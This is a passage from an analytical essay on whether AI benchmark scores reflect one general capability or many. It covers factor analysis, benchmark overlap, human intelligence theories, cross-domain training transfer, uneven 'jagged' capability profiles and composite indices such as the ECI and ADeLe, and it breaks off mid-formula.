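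A five-benchmark battery that adds GPQA Diamond, the graduate-level science test, gives somewhat better evidence. The first component's share of the variance fell from 92% in the second period to 77% in the third. In both periods the first component was stronger than chance would produce, and the second component was not. Krakauer attributes the fall to developers taking different approaches, but gives no confidence interval for it. With seven models in each period, a few unusual ones could account for much of the difference.

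When Krakauer instead added models one by one in order of release, the first component's share on the four-benchmark battery stayed above 90%. The pooled sample includes models released years apart, so their shared trend over time keeps the correlations high even if recent models differ in new ways. Removing a straight-line time trend from the five-benchmark scores lowered the first component's share from 90% to 77% and the mean correlation from 0.82 to 0.71, though all ten correlations remained positive.

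### Overlapping tests

A battery can also produce a large first component by testing one ability several times. With one programming test and one unrelated translation test, the first component accounts for 50% of the variance. Adding three more programming tests that rank the models identically raises its share to 80%. The component then measures only programming, even though its large share makes it look general.

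Real batteries contain similar overlaps. The Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of openly available models, used six benchmarks, including BBH and MMLU-Pro. Sha and Zhao found a correlation of 0.96 between these two, although BBH contains puzzles and MMLU-Pro contains exam questions, mostly academic, in 14 subjects. The correlation stayed between 0.88 and 0.97 in seven subsets of the models.

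Sha and Zhao measure overlap with effective dimensionality, the square of the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the sum of their squares. It ranges from 1, when one component accounts for all the variance, to the number of tests, when all components are equally large. For the three tests in the previous section, with eigenvalues of 2.38, 0.45 and 0.17, it is 9 / 5.90, or about 1.5. For the six leaderboard benchmarks it is 1.7, so they provide roughly as much independent information as two unrelated tests.

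Sha and Zhao also calculated effective dimensionality within 22 benchmarks, using results on individual tasks where available. The number of topics a benchmark covers was a poor guide to its breadth. The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which tests whether models can operate software tools, has 20 categories but an effective dimensionality of 1.5. One version of BigCodeBench, a programming benchmark, has a value of 29. Sha and Zhao treat such values as upper limits because pass-or-fail scores inflate them. Only eight or nine of BigCodeBench's dimensions are stronger than chance would produce.

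The general factor also depends on whether scores are analyzed by question or by subject. MMLU-Pro has an effective dimensionality of 6.8 when each question counts separately, but only 1.1 when Sha and Zhao average the questions by subject. Averaging removes much of the variation specific to single questions, so subject scores look more alike than individual answers do. Composite indices usually use averages, which makes a dominant factor more likely.

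*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 4,000 models' answers to individual questions on the same leaderboard. The researchers compared six possible structures and preferred one with a general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark. A general factor alone fitted the correlations slightly less well and predicted held-out answers less accurately. Separate factors with no general factor predicted those answers as well as the preferred structure but fitted the correlations much worse.

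Some questions were more strongly correlated than even the preferred structure's factors could explain. Flexible structures also fitted well when Hardy and colleagues assigned questions to benchmarks at random, so a good fit is weak evidence that each benchmark measures the ability it is named after. But the general factor stayed strong across different samples of questions, so it does not depend on a few duplicated questions.

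### Near-duplicate models

Models can overlap just as tests do. Many entries on the Open LLM Leaderboard are fine-tuned, merged or compressed versions of a few base models. Twenty versions of one model mostly repeat its strengths and weaknesses, so they give its profile about twenty times the influence on every correlation. They also make estimates look more precise than they are, because entries far outnumber independently developed models.

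Hardy and colleagues measured how much of the variation in leaderboard scores depended on who submitted a model, which partly reflects data and training methods. The submitter accounted for about 9% of the variation, the model's architecture for 4%, and the type of tuning for 2%. Differences in difficulty between the benchmarks accounted for 43%.

They then estimated each model's position on the general factor while adjusting for these influences. The new ranking correlated at 0.86 with the original, but only one model from the original top 1% stayed there, though about 90% of that group remained in the top 10%. The order near the top is therefore much less certain than the overall ranking suggests, and a frontier growth rate depends on those models. The leaderboard covers only openly available models, so the problem may be smaller among the leading companies' systems, which have fewer copies.

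### Missing scores and missing domains

Most models have no score on most benchmarks. In Zhu's snapshot, 513 of the 548 configurations had a score on GPQA Diamond, but only 117 had one on GDPval. Standard factor analysis needs every configuration to have a score on every benchmark, so including GDPval removes most of the sample. Adding a benchmark therefore often changes which models are analyzed.

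In Krakauer's data, adding MMLU-Pro to the five-benchmark battery reduces the sample from 19 models to nine and the first component's share from 90% to 62%. The weight of HumanEval, a programming test, in that component also falls from 0.45 to 0.20. The data cannot separate the effect of adding the benchmark from the effect of losing ten models.

Scores are also not missing at random. Early models lack scores on benchmarks that did not yet exist, and developers rarely run old benchmarks on new models. The models with complete scores therefore tend to come from a narrower range of dates, which can weaken the correlations between benchmarks. They may also be the models that attract the most attention, and their strengths and weaknesses may differ from those of other models.

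Some abilities are not tested at all. Zhu left out MMMU-Pro, the only benchmark in the battery that required models to interpret images, because too few models had scores on it. Kearns used only multiple-choice subtasks from a single benchmark. When the Open LLM Leaderboard closed in March 2025, its operators explained that its six benchmarks did not assess newer reasoning abilities or agentic abilities, which involve carrying out tasks through a series of actions. A general factor cannot show whether an untested ability follows the same pattern as the tested ones.

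### Benchmarks that separate current models

Researchers prefer benchmarks on which current models get different scores. BBH, for example, was built from tasks on which no language model had yet beaten the average human rater. A test that all models pass or all models fail cannot help rank them, so dropping it makes sense. But dropping such tests also hides abilities in which all models are equally good or equally bad. The general factor therefore describes only the differences between current models.

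Differences in difficulty can also make tests of the same ability seem to measure different ones. Suppose five models have capabilities of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and two tests measure exactly the same capability, both with a discrimination of 1. The easy test has a difficulty of −2 and the hard one 2. Under the logistic formula, scores run from 50% to 98% on the easy test and from 2% to 50% on the hard one. The correlation is only 0.79, because the easy test mainly separates the weaker models and the hard test mainly separates the stronger ones. Converting the scores back to capabilities would raise the correlation to 1.

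This may explain one of the three factors that Zhu extracted from the date-adjusted scores, which Zhu describes as physics and hard reasoning. Its highest loadings are 0.99 for CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems, 0.49 for Humanity's Last Exam and 0.38 for τ³-Banking. These are also the three benchmarks whose scores cluster most strongly near the bottom of the scale. The factor could therefore reflect the tests' difficulty as well as their content.

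Saturation can also weaken a benchmark's correlations with other tests, even if the underlying abilities stay closely related. When a benchmark is saturated, random errors or faulty questions account for more of the small differences that remain between models. This could explain part of the decline that Krakauer found, since MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval had become easy for the models of the last period. None of these studies separates the effect of saturation from that of real specialisation.

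### Whether date adjustment removes real progress

One objection to adjusting for release date is that it discards the progress a growth rate is supposed to measure. Newer models really are better, because they use better data, algorithms and training methods. Zhu accepts that the trend over time contains real progress. The adjustment is meant to show how closely benchmark scores agree once release dates are accounted for, which matters to a buyer choosing between models released at about the same time.

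The objection also shows why a weaker factor after adjustment is not evidence against a single capability. Suppose one capability determines all the scores, apart from independent errors. Its trend has a standard deviation of 2, and individual models vary around the trend with a standard deviation of 1. If the errors on each test have a standard deviation of 1, two tests correlate at 5/6, or 0.83. Removing the trend lowers the correlation to 1/2, although the same single capability still determines the scores.

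In the example with translation and geometry, no correlation would remain after removing the time trend. In Krakauer's five-benchmark battery, the mean correlation that remains is 0.71, so models that are unusually good for their release date on one test tend to be unusually good on the others. The sample has only 19 models, but Zhu's date-adjusted data also support one factor. These date-adjusted results are better evidence for a general factor than the larger shares in pooled samples.

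Estimating a yearly growth rate requires keeping the trend in the data. If translation and geometry scores both improve by 10 points a year, an index that averages them correctly shows a 10-point gain, even though the abilities are unrelated. If geometry then stops improving, the index rises by only 5 points a year. The high correlation in earlier years would not have predicted this slowdown, because it came entirely from both scores rising.

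## One underlying ability or many abilities trained together

A strong general factor shows that models that score high on one benchmark tend to score high on others, but not why. One ability may produce all the scores, or the factor may only summarise many separate abilities. The yearly growth rate means something different in each case.

### Causes and summaries

*Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (van der Maas, Kan and colleagues, 2017) explains the distinction with thermometers and economic indices. A factor analysis of readings from several mediocre thermometers in different places would find one factor, temperature, which causes every reading. An economic index also summarises many correlated numbers, but it causes none of them. It rises because companies do better.

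A general factor could reflect one underlying ability, as every thermometer in a room reflects its temperature, so that improving the ability would raise every score. It could also summarize many abilities, as a stock index summarizes many companies, so that improving one ability would raise the factor but might leave the others unchanged. Correlations between scores cannot show which is the case.

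### Spearman's single ability and Thomson's dice

The psychologist Charles Spearman argued for a general factor in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured* (1904). He took the proportional columns in his table of test correlations as proof of this factor. If a single factor explains the correlations, each one is the product of two tests' loadings on that factor, so a test with twice the loading of another correlates twice as strongly with every remaining test. Spearman later attributed the factor to a kind of mental energy.

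Thomson (1916), in *A Hierarchy without a General Factor*, used dice to produce almost the same pattern without a general factor. Each die stood for a small component of ability, and a test score was the total of several dice. Two tests correlated because they shared some dice. If one test uses *n* dice, another uses *m*, and they share *s*, the correlation is *s* / √(*n* × *m*). Two of Thomson's tests used 20 and 21 dice and shared 5, which gives 5 / √420, or 0.24.

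A single common factor can reproduce the correlations among a set of tests exactly, even when no skill is used in all of them. Suppose four tests draw on four unrelated skills: recalling facts, calculating, following instructions and keeping track of a long text. Each test uses three of the skills equally and leaves out a different one, so any two tests share two skills. The correlation between any two tests is then 2 / √(3 × 3), or 0.67. The first principal component accounts for 75% of the variance, and a single common factor with a loading of 0.82 on each test reproduces all six correlations.

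Thomson's construction had ten tests and 145 components. Of the components, 109 each belonged to a single test, and the other 36 each belonged to at most five. He and his students threw dice for 36 imaginary boys and applied Spearman's criterion, which should give a value of about 1 if there is a general factor. The average was 1.04. Thomson calculated that researchers would need more than a thousand subjects to distinguish his correlations from those produced by a true general factor.

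Spearman objected that Thomson had arranged the components in advance. Thomson agreed that the arrangement was not random, but replied that a criterion it could satisfy cannot prove a general factor. He claimed only that the mathematics left open whether general ability was real. *Measuring mental capacity*, a much later comparison, similarly concludes that a modern version of Thomson's model is statistically indistinguishable from Spearman's, though the two describe the brain very differently.

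### Abilities that help each other grow

Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues proposed a third explanation, mutualism, in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (2006). In their model, abilities start out unrelated and become correlated because each helps the others develop. For example, a better memory makes it easier to learn strategies, and good strategies make memory more efficient.

The model borrows its equation from the study of animal populations. Each ability *x* grows at a rate *a* towards its own limit *K*, and the other abilities add to its growth:

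d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = *a*ᵢ*x*ᵢ(1 − *x*ᵢ/*K*ᵢ) + *a*ᵢ Σⱼ *M*ᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ*x*ᵢ/*K*ᵢ

The sum covers all the other abilities, and *M*ᵢⱼ is the strength with which ability *j* helps ability *i*. Growth stops when *x*ᵢ = *K*ᵢ + Σⱼ *M*ᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ, so an ability ends up at its own limit plus a contribution from each of the others. If there are 16 abilities, each with a limit of 3, and every strength is 0.05, each ability settles at 12 instead of the 3 it would reach without help, because 3 + 15 × 0.05 × 12 = 12.

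Suppose one person's limit for memory is one unit higher than average. That person's memory ends up 1.14 units higher, and each of the other 15 abilities ends up 0.19 units higher. Many such small effects produce a correlation of about 0.5 between any two abilities across people, even though the limits are uncorrelated.

Van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people this way. They then simulated 1,000 more whose abilities did not strengthen each other, but whose limits on those abilities correlated at 0.5, as if they all depended on one resource. Both simulations produced correlations between abilities close to 0.5, and a one-factor model fitted both. When the effects of abilities on each other are all equally strong, mutualism predicts exactly the same correlations as a one-factor model with equal loadings.

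All three accounts of human intelligence have critics. After a century of research, researchers still disagree about what Spearman's factor is. Critics of Thomson's model point out that some very narrow tests load highly on the general factor, though a narrow test should draw on few components. Gignac argued against mutualism on the grounds that the factor is already stable at age three, before abilities have had long to influence each other. Van der Maas and a co-author dispute his premise.

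Measuring people repeatedly can help distinguish between explanations that fit the same correlations. Kievit and colleagues (2017), in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development*, followed 785 people aged 14 to 25 and tested 566 of them twice, about 18 months apart. Those who started with larger vocabularies improved more in reasoning, and those who started with better reasoning gained more vocabulary. Mutualism predicts this pattern, but the theory that a single underlying ability is growing does not. Kievit, Hofman and Nation (2019), in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children*, found the same pattern in 227 children aged six to eight.

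### Deep and contingent accounts of AI scores

In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Greg Burnham describes two worlds that would produce much the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs how well models do on seemingly unrelated tasks. Developers can improve models only by raising that ability, which makes the models better at everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and each takes its own work to improve. Developers do all of this work because customers want models that can do many things.

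AI's history has examples of both. AlphaGo played the board game Go better than any human but could do nothing else. Early large language models learned only to predict text, yet they overtook specialised systems on many language tasks.

In the contingent world, abilities can correlate even without Thomson's shared components. Unrelated abilities, such as translation and geometry, will correlate if both improve over time, or if some developers improve everything quickly while others improve everything slowly.

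Burnham analyzed the data behind the ECI, which then combined 39 benchmarks. He kept benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores, and used the best score where a model had several reasoning settings. He converted the scores to logits, a scale that stretches differences near 0% and 100%, so that a rise from 89% to 99% counts about six times as much as one from 50% to 60%. He then filled each missing score with a weighted average from the five most similar models.

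The first principal component accounted for about half the variance, less than the 66% to 90% in the studies above. His tests also covered video, computer use and a factory-building game, and this variety may explain part of the difference. The weights he lists for this component are all positive and fairly even, from 0.19 to 0.30.

In a parallel analysis, the second component was borderline and the rest looked like noise. The second component has positive weights on simulated office work (0.42) and operating a computer (0.37 and 0.35 on two benchmarks), and negative weights on understanding video (−0.35) and the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems (−0.26). A colleague of Burnham's recognised this pattern as characteristic of Anthropic's Claude models. The five models that score highest on the component are all Claude models, and the five lowest are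 all from OpenAI, including GPT-5. Burnham therefore named the component "Claudiness".

Anthropic concentrated on agentic programming, but its models did not also become exceptional at advanced mathematics. He considers this weak evidence for the contingent world, in which abilities improve together because developers train them together. If one ability underlay all the others, the focus on programming should have improved the models' mathematics just as much.

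The filled-in scores weaken this evidence further. If the models most similar to a Claude model are other Claude models, the filled-in values repeat the family's pattern and make the component look stronger. Five Claude models are also not five independent cases. A single ability could still account for the first component, while each company's specialisation accounts for the second.

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* looks for causes in the correlations that remain after removing the general factor. Krakauer argues that if the same benchmarks stay grouped in every period, the groups reflect how the models work. The results were mixed. The correlation between competition mathematics and graduate-level science fell from 0.92 in one period to 0.13 in the next, with seven models in each, while several other pairs changed little.

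Removing the first component from five benchmarks with almost equal weights leaves remainders that add up to nearly zero for each model. The correlations between these remainders must then average about −0.25, whatever the models' skills. Krakauer also interprets the many negative correlations as trade-offs between skills, but the average is −0.24, close to what the calculation alone would produce.

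### Testing unusual tasks

Burnham suggests testing models on an unusual task that was absent from their training. If scores still followed the general factor, that would support the deep account. The visual puzzles of Haznitrama and colleagues come close to such a test. Scores on them have a near-zero correlation with scores on conventional benchmarks, which favours separate abilities, although the result rests on only ten models.

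Outsiders do not know what developers trained their models on, so they cannot be sure which tasks are unusual. Burnham also suspects that benchmarks attract more attention when the best models do badly on them. If so, a collection of well-known unusual tests would overstate how separate the abilities are.

### Training in one domain and testing in others

Training experiments give more direct evidence, because researchers can change one ability and measure the effect on others. They train a model on problems from one domain, typically by reinforcement learning, which rewards it for correct answers, and then test it in other domains. If the scores depend on one underlying ability, they should rise in every domain. If they depend on separate abilities that developers usually train together, only scores in the trained domain should rise.

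Some gains from training spread widely across domains. In *REASONING GYM* (2025), training only on games raised scores by 21.8% in algebra and 13.1% in a category called cognition, even though the models remained poor at the games. In *When Domains Interact* (2026), the small open model Qwen3-4B-Base gained about 20 percentage points on a mathematics benchmark whether the training problems came from mathematics, science, logic or puzzles.

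Other abilities improved little unless they were trained directly. In the same experiments, training in other domains raised science scores less readily than mathematics scores and hardly changed logic and puzzle scores. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) similarly reports that mathematics, programming and science benefited from training in other domains, while logic, simulation and questions about tables benefited little.

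Transfer can also be negative. In *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025), training a model on one set of mathematics problems raised its average puzzle score from 9% to 24%, and training on another set raised it to 21%, but both made the model worse at programming. The puzzle gain conflicts with *When Domains Interact*, so transfer between two domains may depend on the model and the tasks. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) compares more than 20 open models with strong mathematics scores and finds that the gains carry over to other domains in some models but not others.

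Thomson's model fits this mixture better than either of Burnham's worlds alone. In the four-test example, training that improves only calculation raises three tests and leaves the fourth unchanged. *SPIRAL* (2025), which trains models on competitive games, offers some evidence of such components. The models worked through problems case by case about as often in mathematics (71%) as in games (72%), but calculated expected values much less often in mathematics (28%) than in games (78%). The similar rates of case-by-case work do not prove that the models learned it from games, since mathematics calls for it anyway.

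Some apparent transfer may come from knowledge the models already had. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning* attributes the broad gains in mathematics, programming and science to the large amount of material on those subjects in the models' original training text. Training in other domains readily improved scores on easy mathematics and programming benchmarks, but improved scores on harder ones considerably less. If this explanation is right, many kinds of training can bring out an existing skill, but learning something new in one field need not improve performance in another.

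Better answer formatting can also inflate the gains. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), reinforcement learning on finding counterexamples raised a small model's score from 13% to 65% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. On GSM8K, where the model already formatted its answers correctly, the score rose only from 83% to 88%. GSM8K left less room for improvement, but much of the MATH-500 gain could come from formatting. Training by imitation did not improve the GSM8K score, so transfer also depends on the training method.

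Several of these experiments used small open models and a single round of training in one domain. The largest developers train much bigger models on many domains at once, and transfer in those models could be stronger or weaker.

### Growth under each account

If one ability underlies the scores, the yearly growth rate describes that ability. Forecasters could then apply the rate to tasks the benchmarks don't cover, and replacing benchmarks would have little effect on the rate as long as the new ones measured the same ability on the same scale.

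If the abilities are separate, the rate depends on where developers put their effort. Suppose an index averages five separate abilities, and a year's work can add 50 points in total. If developers spread the work evenly, each ability rises by 10 points and so does the index. If they put it all into two of these abilities, those rise by 25 points each and the index still rises by 10. But if they move half the work to abilities the index doesn't measure, the index rises by only 5, so growth appears to halve even though developers achieved just as much.

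Burnham expects progress to continue even in a contingent world. Developers have the money and methods to keep improving many abilities at once, but they have to pay for each gain, so broad progress would continue only as long as revenue and investment support it. He notes that developers already spend heavily on specialised training data. This spending fits the contingent account, but it would also make sense if training on such data transferred well to other tasks.

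A growth rate can be meaningful even if the gains have no common cause. *On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) defines generality as a model's expected performance over a range of tasks, with no hidden trait behind it. On this definition, a yearly rate is the rise in average performance on those tasks. The rate can be accurate for those tasks but a poor guide to others, and it changes if the mix of tasks changes.

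A shift in priorities would affect the index less if gains in one ability transfer to others. In the five-ability example, moving half the work to untested abilities cuts growth from 10 points to 5 if nothing transfers, and leaves it at 10 if everything does. The training experiments suggest that transfer is partial in small models, and that mathematics benefits more than logic from work in other domains.

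## Uneven capability profiles

An AI model can answer graduate-level science questions better than most people and still fail puzzles that most people solve. Researchers call such unevenness jaggedness, and some see it as a reason not to measure AI capability with a single number. The word has three common meanings, which affect a yearly growth rate in different ways:

- **Unevenness relative to people.** Models are stronger than people in some fields and weaker in others.
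- **Differences in profile between models.** One model is better at programming and another at mathematics, although their average scores are the same.
- **Failures on similar tasks.** A model solves a problem but fails when the wording changes slightly.

An early use of "jagged" to describe uneven AI capability comes from a field experiment with management consultants. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) recounts that Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023) described a "jagged technological frontier", where AI substantially improved the consultants' work on some realistic tasks and made it worse on others that seemed similar. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy later wrote of "jagged intelligence". *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) lists several dimensions of jaggedness from recent work and says its systematic study is at an early stage.

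### Uneven relative to people

Suppose three models score 5%, 10% and 15% on a set of puzzles and 60%, 75% and 90% on science questions. People score 95% on the puzzles and 40% on the science questions. The models' abilities are very uneven relative to people's, but their two sets of scores correlate perfectly, so a single general factor accounts for all the variance among the models.

This is possible because standardised scores show how the three models differ on the puzzles but not that all three are bad at them.

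The people don't fit anywhere on the models' scale. In the ECI formula, a higher capability means a higher expected score on every benchmark, but the people's puzzle score would place them above the best model and their science score would place them below the weakest. Adding them as a fourth test-taker changes the correlation between the two tests from 1 to −0.76.

A growth rate can describe progress from one model to the next without showing how far models are from human ability. The scale has no single human level, so nobody can use a rate of 14 points a year to calculate when models will match humans.

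### A statistical model with four abilities

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, a research group, encountered this problem when it added human results to its own version of the ECI. The lab had to exclude eight benchmarks that people find easy, including the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI, from its one-dimensional version. In September 2026, it reported a version with four abilities that includes those benchmarks.

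The data combine AI models' benchmark scores with about 50 scores for nine groups of people, which the lab calls tiers. The tiers range from average people, through skilled generalists such as researchers who answer questions outside their own field, to committees of domain experts.

Each test-taker, whether an AI model or a human tier, has four abilities. Each benchmark has a difficulty and four loadings, one for each ability. The lab multiplies each ability by its loading, adds the results and compares the sum with the difficulty. As in the ECI, an S-shaped curve converts the gap into an expected score, but here the curve starts from the score that guessing would produce.

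Two abilities are enough to reproduce all four scores in the example with puzzles and science. Suppose each test depends on one ability, with a loading of 1, a difficulty of 0 and no guessing. The best model then has an ability of −1.7 in puzzles and 2.2 in science, and people have 2.9 and −0.4.

The abilities are harder to identify from real data. Only 6% of the possible pairs of test-taker and benchmark have a score, and the average test-taker has about six scores. With so few scores, many combinations of abilities and loadings fit equally well, and the lab's first runs split between two sets of abilities.

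The lab therefore added two assumptions, known in Bayesian statistics as priors. The first fixes part of the ranking of human groups, for example by requiring domain experts to be at least as good as skilled generalists in every ability. The second makes it likely that each AI model is better than its predecessor in the same family. With both assumptions, all ten runs produced the same four abilities. The runs still disagreed when the lab used only the first assumption, or three abilities instead of four.

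| Ability | Typical benchmarks | Best AI models compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI and other visual puzzles | Probably above average people, below domain experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath, tests of biology and chemistry | Above all nine tiers, with a probability of 85% to 95% |
| Agentic capabilities | SWE-Bench Pro, Remote Labor Index and other long tasks | About level with skilled generalists |
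| Legacy question answering | BoolQ, OpenBookQA and other older tests | Unknown, because the current best models have no scores on the defining tests |

AI's lead in science is weaker evidence of research ability than it seems. Every AI model since 2023 scores above the human tiers on this scale, which the lab attributes to tests that reward broad recall. On GPQA Diamond, skilled people working outside their own field score 22%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four answers.

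The lab compared the versions by estimating how well each would predict a score left out of the data. It added up the logarithms of the probabilities that each version gave to the left-out scores. The total was about 1,000 higher with four abilities than with one (standard error 33). Removing the two added assumptions lowered the four-ability total by only about 107, so most of the advantage comes from the extra abilities.

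This is strong evidence that one number cannot describe people and AI models together, but weaker evidence about AI models alone, because the comparison included the human tiers, which a one-dimensional scale fits badly.

The positions of the human tiers are also uncertain. Four of the ten runs placed them differently, mainly by putting them lower in agentic capabilities. In those runs, the best AI models are close to passing every tier in agentic work but are still below average people in fluid intelligence. Both sets of positions fit the data equally well, and the lab's main results use the six runs in the majority. More human scores could settle which set is right, as two of the nine tiers have only one score each and a third has two.

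### Rating the questions

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) rate how much each question demands of a model on 18 predefined scales. Their method, ADeLe (annotated demand levels), measures abilities without comparing models with each other. Eleven scales cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover areas of knowledge, and the other two cover how unusual a task is and how long it takes.

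Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 or more, and every level has a written description and three example questions. A story about a character who wrongly believes that her marble is still in its basket might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-4o applied the scales to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. Its ratings agreed well with the consensus of five people, at 0.86 on average, where 1 is perfect agreement.

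To measure one ability, Zhou and colleagues select the questions on which no other demand is higher than the demand for that ability. They calculate a model's success rate at each level of that demand and fit an S-shaped curve. The model's ability is the level at which the curve crosses 50%. For knowledge of natural science, 3,785 questions qualify. Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, answers 62% of them correctly and has an ability of 4.3.

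The ability score depends much less on the mix of questions than the percentage does. If the test contained 500 copies of each level-5 question, Llama's accuracy would fall below 40%, but its success rate at each level and its ability score of 4.3 would stay the same. Unlike the ECI, ADeLe takes difficulty from the written scales rather than from other models' results, so adding a new model cannot change an older model's score.

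The profiles of 15 models differ in their relative strengths as well as their overall level. Knowledge depends mostly on a model's size. Models trained to reason are better at logic, mathematics and picking out relevant information, even when they are small. A small reasoning model can therefore be better at logic than a larger model but know less. Unlike unevenness relative to people, these differences between models weaken the correlations between benchmarks and make an index depend more on its weights.

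Zhou and colleagues also used the ratings to predict which questions a model would answer correctly. Their predictor assigned a higher probability of success to a question the model solved than to one it failed 84% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The figure was 81% for types of task new to the predictor and 75% for entirely new benchmarks. Six of the 18 dimensions predicted success about as well as the full set.

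### The case against factor analysis

In a later essay, the ADeLe Team argues that factor analysis suits people better than AI. The structure of human abilities is stable, whereas the population of AI models changes every few months, and an ability no longer shows up in the factors once almost every model has it. The team blames these changes and overly narrow test batteries for the conflicting reports of one, two and three factors.

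The team makes a similar objection to the ECI, whose scale depends on the models and benchmarks in the data. The objection is correct in principle, but the resulting changes in scores can be small. For example, one revision changed Gemini 3 Pro's value by 0.9 points, which equals about three weeks of frontier progress.

The essay also calls it inconsistent to believe both that language models have only one to three underlying abilities and that they are jagged. The two beliefs conflict only if "jagged" means that models' profiles differ greatly from each other. The three models in the puzzle example have a single factor and are still very uneven relative to people.

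ADeLe's profiles depend on the researchers' choice of scales rather than on the sample of models. The researchers accept that other lists of abilities could work and propose judging them by how well they explain and predict results. The published profiles also stop at OpenAI's o1, and the test battery had too few very hard questions even for that generation. The best models still succeeded fairly often at the highest level of demand.

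### A profile based on human abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores AI on ten broad abilities from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists built from a century of factor analyses. Each ability is worth up to 10 points, for a maximum of 100.

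| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning on new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Hendrycks and colleagues give GPT-5 full marks in mathematics but none for storing new information in long-term memory, such as remembering a conversation from the day before. Their project's website has scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the profile does not describe the models of 2026.

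Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the total score can mislead. A system with 90 points but no long-term memory would have a kind of amnesia that severely limited its usefulness. Strong abilities can also hide weak ones. For example, developers compensate for missing memory by giving models very long inputs, but this becomes expensive and fails on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context.

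Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that a simple average lets strong abilities make up for missing ones. The geometric and harmonic means penalise imbalance, the harmonic more heavily. For abilities of 80% and 20%, the arithmetic mean is 50%, the geometric mean (the square root of their product) is 40%, and the harmonic mean is 32%. Fourati's measure averages the scores from a continuous range of means between the arithmetic and the harmonic.

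On this measure GPT-4 scores 7% and GPT-5 scores 24%, compared with simple averages of 27% and 58% in Fourati's data. The stricter measure therefore shows a smaller gain in points (17 instead of 31) but a larger proportional gain (a factor of 3.4 instead of 2.1).

The exact values deserve little weight. A single score of zero makes the geometric and harmonic means zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny constant, and the result depends partly on the size of that constant. He also points out that 24% is closer than 58% to GPT-5's scores of 10% to 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a harder version of the ARC-AGI puzzles. But percentages on different tests have no common unit, so the similarity could be a coincidence.

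### Human ability as the reference

Hendrycks and colleagues chose people as the reference because people are the only existing example of general intelligence. Their scale gives a well-educated adult full marks in every ability, so the human profile is flat by definition. With a different reference, the human profile would be uneven. Compared with the best model in the puzzle example, people score more than six times as high on the puzzles and less than half as high on science.

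How uneven a system's profile looks also depends on which people it is compared with. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), from Google DeepMind, proposes comparing AI systems with a sample of people on ten faculties. A system could be above the median person in all ten but below the 99th percentile in several. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) similarly links the judgment that GPT-4 and GPT-5 are jagged to a standard that requires them to match a well-educated adult across the whole profile.

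How uneven a model's capabilities look can depend heavily on which humans it is compared with. In the four-ability data, skilled generalists score 98% on ARC-AGI and 22% on GPQA Diamond. A model that scored 90% on both would be 8 points behind them on ARC-AGI and 68 points ahead on GPQA Diamond. Domain experts score 81% on GPQA Diamond, which would cut the model's lead on that test to 9 points.

Categories of human ability may also fit AI poorly. Zhou and colleagues consider working memory and processing speed, two of the ten abilities in the table, not very informative about AI systems. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) attributes AI's uneven profile to its training, in which progress concentrates where data and evaluation metrics are plentiful and stalls where they are scarce. It also argues that current benchmarks mostly do not measure abilities such as lifelong learning and emotional intelligence.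 If so, an index built from those benchmarks can rise steadily while these abilities do not improve.

Human ability is still a useful reference for some purposes, such as judging whether a model could take over a job. Employers designed most jobs around the combination of abilities that people have, so a model that lacks one of them may be unable to take over a job even if it excels at the rest. Measuring the rate of progress between models does not require a comparison with people.

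### Failures on similar tasks

Averages over a field can hide unevenness within it. Gans's model explains how a system can be reliable on average and still fail on a task close to one it handles well. In the model, tasks are points along a line. The AI has the correct answer at some points and estimates the answers in between, so its errors are largest in the middle of wide gaps between those points.

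Gans illustrates this with a bridge whose pylons stand for the known answers. The spans between pylons alternate between 2 metres and 8 metres, so the average span is 5 metres. But the long spans make up 80% of the bridge's length, so the average weighted by the distance walked on each span is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. Someone who considers spans of up to 6 metres safe would accept the bridge based on the simple average, but reject it based on the weighted average.

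In the full model, the known points lie at random along the line, with an average density of λ per unit of length. The average gap is 1/λ, but a randomly chosen task falls in a gap with an average length of 2/λ. The correct answer varies along the line like a random walk. For a task at distance *d* from one end of a gap of length *X*, the expected squared error is

*d*(*X* − *d*) / *X*

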